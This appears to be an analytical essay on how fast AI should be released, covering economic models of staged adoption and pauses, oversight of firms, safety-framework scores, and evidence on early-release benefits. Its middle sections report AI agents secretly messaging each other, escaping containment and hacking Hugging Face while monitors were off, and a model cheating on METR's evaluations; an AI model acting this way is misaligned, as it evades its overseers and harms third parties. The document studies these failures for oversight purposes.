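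Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns whether a new technology is safe by waiting. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, expand slowly, and speed up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

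In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, a disaster has an initial probability of 20% and, if it is coming, arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption partly because they assume that greater capability makes misuse more damaging. It also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The published version of their paper (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that faster growth calls for slower adoption only when the damage from a disaster is large.

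These figures are far too uncertain to use as a timetable. On Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce the estimated probability of one only from 20% to about 8%, which is why adoption in their model is so slow. Society would learn much faster if the danger usually appeared within two years. The model describes how a technology spreads through a whole economy, so a firm can't use it to decide whether to wait three more weeks before a launch. It is more useful for deciding the order of expansion, since a firm can offer an AI model for low-risk work before allowing it in hospitals.

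Gans assumes the opposite about learning, that only use can reveal a danger. If 30% of people use a dangerous technology, there is a 30% chance that the harm becomes apparent. When society can reverse adoption, this favours faster adoption, sometimes even of a technology that people expect to do harm at first. With the payoffs from the two-period example, one period of full use loses value on average once the chance of danger exceeds 25%. But full release with the power to withdraw is worthwhile up to a 40% chance of danger, because the product may turn out to be safe and then pay off in the second period.

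When society can't reverse adoption, Gans finds that the best pace depends on what people would have done if they couldn't learn from use. Optimists, who would have adopted the technology fully, should hold some use back, while pessimists, who would have avoided it, may want to allow a little use in order to learn. In the original example, with a 20% chance of danger, the best irreversible release on Gans's assumptions goes to two-thirds of users and is worth about 4.7, compared with 4 for releasing to everyone. Withholding the product from a third of users limits the damage if it is dangerous and still leaves a two-in-three chance of exposing the danger.

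Gans also argues that laboratory tests can replace real use when the thing tested behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as in much of medicine and building safety. The tests are less reliable when people change their behavior in response to the product. For example, AI might reduce students' motivation at first and later give them new ways to learn, but a short test would detect only the first effect. A regulator who relied on that test might hold back a helpful product.

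### Who decides the size of the trial

Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can offer a product to a limited group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The chance of learning something rises with the size of the group, but each extra user adds less. In one version of their formula, a trial with a quarter of the users needed for certainty gives a 50% chance of learning something, and a trial with 1% gives a 10% chance. A small trial therefore reveals more for its size than in Gans's model, where the chance of exposing a danger rises in proportion to use. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, called Project Glasswing, as a real example of such a trial.

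They find that the developer will test less cautiously than society would want, for two reasons. It ignores most of the harm to people outside the sale, and it expects that harm to be smaller than society does. Suppose each use of a product is worth $10 to the user but costs everyone else a total of $20. The developer can sell it at a profit even though society would be better off without it. In the model, the developer sometimes skips a trial that society would require, or runs the trial on too many people. Afterwards it may also release a product that society would withdraw.

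Economists' usual solution is a tax equal to the harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, such a tax works if the government can set a different rate for each sector. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the tax fails when developers and regulators disagree about the risk and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes. A developer who is sure that its product is harmless expects to pay almost nothing under a tax on actual harm, so the tax barely affects its decision. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator instead decide whether the product needs a trial, then use the results to decide whether the firm may release it or must withdraw it.

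This solution depends on their model's explicit assumption that the product can be withdrawn completely after the trial, leaving no effect on the second period. This assumption is reasonable for a hosted model tested for a month by a few thousand people, but not for open weights or for a school that has redesigned its courses.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a technology in both ways, by expanding it and by letting time pass. The firm can never reduce the scale it has reached. It may know more than the regulator, and it likes risk more than society does because it bears too little of the harm or gets too much of the gain. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

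Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the scale a firm may reach at each date and revises the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that stays below the cap pays no penalty. For example, a regulator might allow an AI agent 100,000 users in its first month and a million in its second if the first month went well. If the evidence was bad or too thin, the cap would stay where it was. Staged releases already work roughly like this, except that the firm sets its own cap.

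They prove that this rule gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better. A firm that knows more may stop below the cap. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, any information that leads it to stop would also justify stopping for society, so on average society does at least as well as under the regulator's direct control.

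Many other rules could provide the same guarantee, but a regulator might later want to abandon them. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may change its plans to influence the next one.

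The guarantee concerns only average outcomes, so disaster remains possible. It protects against the regulator's ignorance of the firm, but not against the regulator's mistakes about the technology. If the regulator badly underestimates the danger, its cap will be too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

They also write that the 2023 call to pause training larger models seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a great deal by building them. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker, because a risk may have been too great even if the harm never happened.

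### When a pause should come first

In most of these models, time is useful because people learn whether a product is dangerous. They can also use the time to make it safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. (Gan and Gans are different economists.) The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator wants to promise a ceiling on the risk in any month and a deadline that prevents any advance from arriving more than 12 months late, in case a rival catches up.

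A month's pause in development reduces the risk from later models, because the laboratory can apply what it learns to them, but it also means another month of running the current model, which carries some risk of its own. Gan uses a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI overtakes the best human experts after 18 months of development at full speed, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start, a month of ordinary safety research would remove about 8% of the risk ahead, while running the current model would add very little, so a pause removes about 50 times as much risk as it adds. From about month 16, a pause increases the total risk, because the current model is already dangerous and less risk lies ahead for the research to reduce.

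In this scenario, an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan finds that developing further before pausing is better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose much of their value as models change. If research productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge loses its value, the best time to start the pause is a little after month 9. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe only slightly, to 27% from 30% with an immediate pause. If only one of the two conditions holds, the laboratory should pause at once or within about two months.

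The same pause would still break the monthly ceiling in Gan's scenario, which is about 5% for three leading companies combined. To keep both promises, the laboratory would have to continue putting its spare computing power into safety after the pause. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but this plan works if the research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan's scenario assumes. Customers would lose up to 13% of the value of five years' services under the plan. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive, no plan can keep both promises.

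Gan describes the numbers as judgements, not estimates, and notes that AI researchers in surveys give a median chance of catastrophe of 5% to 10%. A lower figure changes how much a pause is worth but not, by itself, the reasons for pausing early. Gan's model is about the pace of development, so delaying a product while using the AI model internally doesn't count as a pause. The risk from the current AI model continues for as long as anyone runs it.

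### What the models leave out

None of these models includes several competing firms. Guerreiro and colleagues model a single developer, as do Koh and Sanguanmoo, and Gan uses a fixed deadline to represent a rival. When one firm waits, a competitor may release a similar product anyway, and society then loses much of the benefit of the delay. The firm that waited can still learn from its competitor's mistakes, as Google could from ChatGPT's. Competition also complicates a speed limit. If a regulator allows each of ten firms a million users, total exposure could reach ten million users, so the regulator would also need an industry-wide limit.

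Harms that appear late are a more basic problem. In the two-period example, suppose a dangerous product does damage in both periods but nobody can detect it until the end of the second. The power to withdraw after one period is then useless, and the value of full release falls from 10 to 4, while the value of a trial falls from 8.2 to 2.2. A year without bad news is weak evidence about a harm that takes five years to appear, yet Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that a period without bad news is good news. Guerreiro and colleagues do allow short-run effects to differ from long-run ones, and in their model some uncertainty remains after a trial. A short trial would miss a gradual loss of skill among students, for example, and withdrawal would be much harder by the time anyone noticed it.

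Regulators also know less than most of the models require. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes depend on the likely damage in each sector, and they acknowledge that this information may be hard to get. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that everyone can see the results of a trial, but firms hold most of the evidence and choose what to publish. To apply Gan's ceiling, outside assessors would have to measure the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

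Such ignorance does less harm when a release can be undone. Suppose a regulator approves the product in the two-period example because it believes the chance of danger is 20%, when a better assessment would have put it at 30%. If the firm can't withdraw the product, the release has an expected value of −4, not the 4 the regulator expected. If the firm can withdraw it after one period, the expected value is still positive, at 5. A regulator that can't estimate the danger well therefore has good reason to ask for proof that withdrawal works. It could, for example, require the firm to practise switching users back to the old version while the product still has few users.

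## Checking who can stop or correct a release

Oversight is the people and procedures that can detect a problem and delay, limit or withdraw a product. The ability to withdraw a product quickly is of little use if nobody notices the fault for a month, or if the person who notices can't get anyone to act. Much of oversight is set out in written rules, appointments and contracts, so outsiders can examine part of it before anything goes wrong.

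### Six questions to ask of a firm

| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a launch? | A named person or committee with no stake in the launch | "Leadership", or nobody in particular |
| Who can overrule them? | A board committee that records its reasons | The executive who wants the launch |
| Do outsiders test before release, and may they publish? | Yes, including findings the firm dislikes | They publish only what the firm approves |
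| How does the firm monitor use? | Continuously, including use by its own staff | It waits for complaints |
| How quickly can it limit or withdraw the product? | It has practised, and knows how long it takes | It has never tried |
| Can staff raise alarms safely? | They have protection, and past reports led to action | They have signed agreements not to criticise the firm |

OpenAI has answered the first two questions in writing. Under its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the advisers. There is a case for keeping that power, since advisers responsible only for safety may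 give too little weight to what users lose from a delay, but it is most dangerous when nobody has authority over the executives who use it.

At OpenAI, a board committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. Two actual delays are better evidence of the committee's power than an organisation chart, although OpenAI hasn't published when or why they happened. The campaign also found that every member of the non-profit's board except Kolter sat on the company's board too, and that there was no public sign the committee had its own staff. If its part-time directors depend on executives for information, they can't veto anything they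 aren't told about.

Other firms are less clear about who can stop a release. The index's reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could do so against the wishes of its executives. They found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over release decisions, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker. Anthropic does have a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Outside testers now have more access to models than they used to. OpenAI has used them since GPT-4, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let METR test models they were using internally. Publishing the results is harder than getting access. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR changed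 none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Earlier, at OpenAI's request, METR (2025) removed a comparison between a published paper and its draft. The conclusions stayed the same, but readers lost some of the evidence about how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice.

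Even a tester with good access may not get a clear result. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a person would need. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

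In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other groups assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. The arrangement will be most useful if assessors can publish findings that OpenAI would rather keep private.

A firm's best figure for how quickly it can stop a release may cover only part of the delay. Someone has to notice a problem, someone has to decide to act, and engineers have to carry out the decision. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. That is fast, but it leaves out the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act. Apple took about five weeks to suspend its false news summaries, and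 switching them off can have taken little of that time.

Staff are often the first to notice a problem, so it matters what happens to those who speak up. Of the nine firms in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but marked the firm down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a person to criticise the company. Even the best firms scored at or near zero on some later stages of the process, such as standards for investigating a report. A firm could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many warnings it received and what it did about them.

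### How researchers scored the safety frameworks

A safety framework is useful to outsiders if they can use it to predict what the firm will do and check afterwards whether the firm did it. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who decides and who checks. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance, on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Two others checked the scores for consistency. A promise that the firm "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" it. The team published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so firms can dispute specific ones.

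Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. But a firm that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap was widest in governance, where a firm that copied the best practices would score 75% and the median firm scored 20%. Only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 firms scored zero on internal audit. None of the firms promised not to interfere with outside testers' findings. These measures require no scientific breakthrough, since banks and airlines have had them for years.

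Other gaps are harder to fill. Almost no firm had a process for finding kinds of risk that it hadn't already listed. Plans for preventing a model from escaping human control mostly described research still to be done. OpenAI's framework, for instance, left the safeguards for models with "Critical" capabilities to a later update. In 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for hacking. According to Not For Private Gain, the company still hadn't written the update and had to choose safeguards as it went along.

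Stelling and colleagues judged whether a promise existed, not whether it was good or whether the firm kept it. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A firm with careful staff but few written promises would score worse than its practice deserves. The researchers also work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati firm that came third. They disclosed this, but G42's scores still call for more caution than the others. The version of Anthropic's policy they scored was replaced by the company in February 2026.

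### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than frameworks. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded nine firms on 37 indicators in six areas, such as current harms, governance and preparation for extreme risks. Scores ranged from 2.66 (C+) for Anthropic to 0.33 (F) for the French firm Mistral. The Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek scored 0.88, 0.87 and 0.47. The table shows how the large American firms did in both assessments.

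| Firm | Framework study | Index score | Index: governance | Index: current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 (C+) | B | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 (C) | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 (C) | C− | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 (F) | F | F |

The two rankings are similar, but they aren't fully independent, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

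To produce the grades, the institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and sent each firm a survey, which five of the nine completed. Each reviewer read the evidence for the areas they knew about and gave every firm a letter grade in each of those areas. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

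Small differences in the scores are meaningless because reviewers have discretion over grades. If three people graded an area and one of them raised Anthropic from a C to a B, its overall score would rise by about 0.06, enough to turn its C+ into a B−. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. The gap of 1.34 between Anthropic and Meta is too large to explain in this way, but reviewers' discretion could easily account for the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

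The index also depends on what firms disclose, which makes it a reasonable way to encourage openness but a poor way to measure safety. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify firms' statements and has to assume that official reports are true. A firm may get an F because it doesn't disclose its good work, or get credit for well-described procedures that its staff ignore.

The institute that publishes the grades also campaigns on extreme risks from AI. One indicator is whether a firm has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, so a firm can lose marks for thinking the prohibition unwise. The institute left the grading to the panel, which limits its influence, but it chose the panel, the indicators and the evidence. Preparation for extreme risks counts for a sixth of the total and is the worst area for almost every firm.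 The grades for current harms are more useful to someone worried mainly about chatbots and teenagers.

Those grades combine scores on standard safety tests with known incidents, privacy, watermarking and military use, so even they don't count how many people were hurt. The institute says they probably understate the real harm. Most of the other indicators measure practices. Good practices should reduce harm, but nobody has shown that a firm with a C causes less harm than a firm with a D.

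OpenAI, for example, ranked first for risk assessment, based on evidence gathered up to June 3. By then, its agents had been secretly exchanging messages for three weeks in the run-up to the industry's most serious known incident of this kind. The reviewers could not have known this, but they did notice the right weakness. They criticised OpenAI because outsiders finished testing its models only after a period of broad internal use.

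### Why firms weakened their pledges to pause

The strictest promise in a safety framework is to stop if the safeguards aren't good enough. Stelling and colleagues scored no firm above 50% on this promise, even in 2025. OpenAI said it would halt development at its highest danger level but didn't promise to withdraw models already in use. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could continue if a competitor's model were equally dangerous. xAI said it "may" shut a system down.

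The promises have since weakened. According to the index, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also weakened its commitments. OpenAI already had its clause about relaxing requirements in response to rivals.

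The firms' main argument against holding back is that it prevents less harm if competitors carry on, and that a firm that pauses loses its influence over how people use the technology. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its earlier policy, writing that if another developer had already created the danger, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause that bound everyone.

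Critics on the index's panel replied that these conditions encourage a race to the bottom. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If four firms each promise to pause only when the other three do, none has to go first, even if all four would prefer to stop. A conditional promise can work when everyone knows what triggers it and somebody can check compliance, but the institute points out that the firms haven't defined what would start a joint pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

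The firms' argument is strongest for misuse, when people could get the same help elsewhere. It is much weaker for accidents, because a model that breaks into somebody's computers adds to the damage no matter how reckless competitors are. A firm could therefore keep an unconditional promise to pause when its own models are out of control, and make only its promises about misuse depend on what competitors do.

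Firms sometimes pause training without a binding pledge to do so. Anthropic has delayed training to improve security, and OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, though only after its agents had broken out again. But outsiders can't rely on a pause that a firm is free to skip.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California has since sued OpenAI, tested several of these arrangements at once. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it had already agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy new laws, which describes automated monitoring, a plan for responding to incidents, and running models in sandboxes with restricted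 outside connections.

That same month, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. About 1,200 of them eventually took part, and around 700 joined the attack. Not For Private Gain compiled this sequence, much of it from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI saw agents communicating but didn't grasp the significance |
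| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 to 7 | Agents crashed an internal server; OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected an attack, announced it publicly |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |

The May messages may not have been an obvious warning at the time, since odd behavior is common in experiments. The decision on June 27 is harder to excuse, because staff had connected the activity to a specific evaluation and had considered whether to stop it. By July 7, a server had also crashed. An ordinary rule, such as pausing any evaluation whose agents interfere with other systems until someone can explain the interference, would have prevented the attack without anyone having to predict it.

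OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after the victim, Hugging Face, had raised the alarm publicly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the company could test the full extent of their hacking ability. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations. Testing the models' full ability is a sensible reason to switch off refusals, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since testers can watch a model without making it less capable.

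Nobody outside the company knows whether the board's safety committee heard about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain argues that the committee may lack the resources to do its job, which is plausible but unproven. The campaign isn't neutral, and two of its report's five authors work for Encode, an advocacy group whose president was on the index's panel.

OpenAI's response became stricter over time. In August it slowed development while it rebuilt its research and training systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In late September it disclosed another escape and paused training. On September 28 it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a major run of reinforcement learning, or training by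 trial and error, before continuing it. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It also trains models without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Such measures require 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

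Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has defended the company's record by saying that the known escapes belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving a few models and a flawed testing procedure that OpenAI has since dropped. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, also reports that on the day of the interview OpenAI published details of the later escape, the first since it introduced preventive measures. Chen's explanation may be right about the earlier escapes, but it can't account for that one. The same article reports that Australia's government learned of a breach of its national health system 84 days after it happened. Faster shutdowns won't help victims who don't know they need to check their systems.

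OpenAI did let outsiders investigate. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so reading them all would have meant nearly 4,000 a day for each researcher. The investigators used AI tools to help, but Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, called those tools "super, super unreliable". The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Aviation investigators have comparable access after a crash without needing the airline's permission.

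### Models that the public never gets

OpenAI says a research model used only inside the company was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Internal deployment can therefore harm people who have never used the model, and a check just before release comes too late to protect them.

Chan told reporters in September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that some safeguards were missing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) noted that both leading firms had acknowledged the gap. Anthropic's Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Chan thought the missing safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents but didn't name any. He also warned that the evaluations firms publish may not reflect how they use the models themselves.

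Some internal oversight works. OpenAI paused its internal deployment of one model after a series of incidents revealed monitoring problems, and in June METR praised the company's "extensive monitoring of internal deployments". One day after METR published that praise, OpenAI's staff decided not to stop the evaluation that led to the attack. The praise and the decision are compatible because OpenAI monitored its staff's everyday use of models more closely than its tests. METR had also warned that nobody could confirm how well the monitoring worked without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. An outside assessor should ask which uses a firm doesn't monitor, as well as how well it monitors the rest.

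Legal duties may also be weaker for models used inside the firm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California can enforce with fines, applies mainly to models released to outsiders. It covers internal use "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. That exception seems to fit the July incident well, but OpenAI's older and broader *Preparedness Framework* makes clearer promises about internal models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also says only that OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI says the two documents work together and that its own practices can go beyond what the law requires.

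Staff at both firms are worried about unreleased models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described these models as much more powerful than the public ones. According to the sources, many employees no longer believed that their firms could release the models safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would put profits first. The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many work at the firms, so the article can't show how common these fears are. It does show that people who know the models well are part of the disagreement.

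OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. It added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some people in the industry nevertheless want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Under that plan, a regulator or critic who examined only releases would never see the most dangerous systems. The six questions would have to apply from the first day staff use a model or, for agents that can reach other computers, from the first day of training.

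## Weighing the gains of early release against the pressure to rush

A committee or regulator that can stop a release still needs to know what the public and the firm would lose if it did. The public would lose the product's benefits during the delay, and the firm would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. These losses can differ greatly in size, so a delay that badly hurts a firm's quarterly results may do its users little harm.

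### The case for releasing early

Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models in steps of increasing ability, watches how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. It was more hesitant in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for nine months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden leap, so it made sense to practise extreme caution on weak systems. It now expects a series of smaller advances, in which learning from the current model is the best way to make the next one safe.

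The benefits may be large enough that a delay would lead to more deaths. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About five million people die each month worldwide. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, setting back all AI progress by a month might result in 500,000 more deaths. Amodei nevertheless wrote the essay to argue for slowing down, and similar arithmetic can support him. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a month's delay would save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 16,000.

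Early release also exposes faults. OpenAI wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety* (2023) that it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology, and Google's answer about eating rocks is a small example. Outsiders also learn from a release, because researchers can test the model and journalists can catch its mistakes. They know only what the firm tells them about an unreleased model.

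OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) adds that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to adapt and write rules. If a firm improved its models privately for five years and then released the best one, teachers, employers and legislators would have to deal with five years of change at once.

Early release also gives defenders new tools. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. A bank that searches its own software with a capable model may find a flaw before a criminal does. But a criminal with the same model can run the same search, so the bank benefits most if it gets the model first, as the first companies to test Claude Mythos did.

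All of this supports releasing AI in small steps more strongly than it supports taking those steps quickly. A school that needs a year to redesign its exams doesn't adapt better if four new models appear during that year. If defenders need a head start, the firm should not release the model to everyone on the first day.

### What controlled studies have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured the benefits by randomly giving AI to some people and not to others. One of the largest, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Half the clinicians had an AI assistant that read their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than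 the others. The study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, whose model powered the assistant, helped run the study.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. Over four weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among people who had the chatbot and 2.6 points among people on a waiting list, a benefit of about 3.5 points. This is good evidence that a chatbot can help some people who would otherwise get nothing, but it doesn't support releasing a general chatbot quickly, because Therabot's makers had spent years developing it for this purpose and staff monitored its conversations during the trial.

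Ordinary people may gain much less from a general model than its test scores suggest. For *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios written by doctors. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details, or received several suggestions and chose the wrong one. The models tested are now old, but a newer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because much of it came from how users and models communicated.

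The results for programmers also vary. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on almost 5,000 developers at three companies and found that an AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by 26%. But when METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, AI made them 19% slower. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. METR tested tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current products. Still, the programmers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is a reason for firms not to cite satisfied users as proof of a benefit.

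These studies measure the gain from having AI compared with not having it. Users usually lose less than that when a release is delayed, because they can keep using last year's model or a competitor's. If the new model reduces diagnostic errors by 18% and the old one by 16%, patients lose only the difference while they wait.

### The lives lost by waiting for safer cars

The best-known calculation of the harm from delay concerns self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves, of the American research institute RAND, compared three policies, which allowed the cars on the road once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Because nobody knew how quickly the technology would improve or spread, they compared the policies in 500 imagined futures.

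In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in all of them, in many cases over half a million more. Kalra and Groves argued that large improvements might take a long time and be hard to achieve before the cars were in use.

A simplified version with invented figures shows where such savings come from. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year and everyone switches to self-driving cars as soon as they are available. Cars that are 10% safer save 4,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 36,000. If the better cars take ten years to develop either way, releasing the first ones immediately saves 40,000 lives over the decade. If experience on the road cuts the development time to five years, early release saves 200,000, mostly because the better cars arrive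 sooner.

Public reaction could reverse the result. Suppose the manufacturers learn nothing from early use, and crashes cause a backlash that delays the better cars by two years while the early ones stay on the road. Early release still saves 40,000 lives in the first decade, but the backlash then leads to 64,000 additional deaths. A careless release can therefore add to the deaths from delay that its supporters want to prevent.

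### Where generative AI differs from cars

RAND had a good baseline for human driving because the United States counts road deaths and miles driven. But nobody knows how often friends give each other dangerous advice about medicines, or how often a person in crisis feels worse after talking to someone. For some uses, such as editing photographs to undress strangers, there is no useful human service for the AI to improve on, so "better than a human" can't serve as the threshold for release.

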